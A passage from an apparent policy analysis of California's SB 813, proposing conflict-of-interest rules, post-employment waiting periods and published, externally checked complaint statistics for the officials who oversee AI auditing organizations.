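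Conflict-of-interest rules for the officials who oversee auditors would help too. The January version of SB 813 would have barred commissioners from owning shares in AI companies, except through funds, and from working for an IVO for a year after leaving. The enacted law has no equivalent for the officials who will designate IVOs, so California will rely on its general ethics rules. A waiting period is useful because IVOs most want to hire the specialists who know enough to judge them, but it may also make those specialists harder for the state to recruit.

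The agency could also publish how many complaints it receives, how many it investigates and how long its investigations take. An outside body should check those figures occasionally. In California, the Legislature can ask the State Auditor to do this. The check need not be expensive, since New York's Comptroller learned a lot from re-examining only 32 companies.
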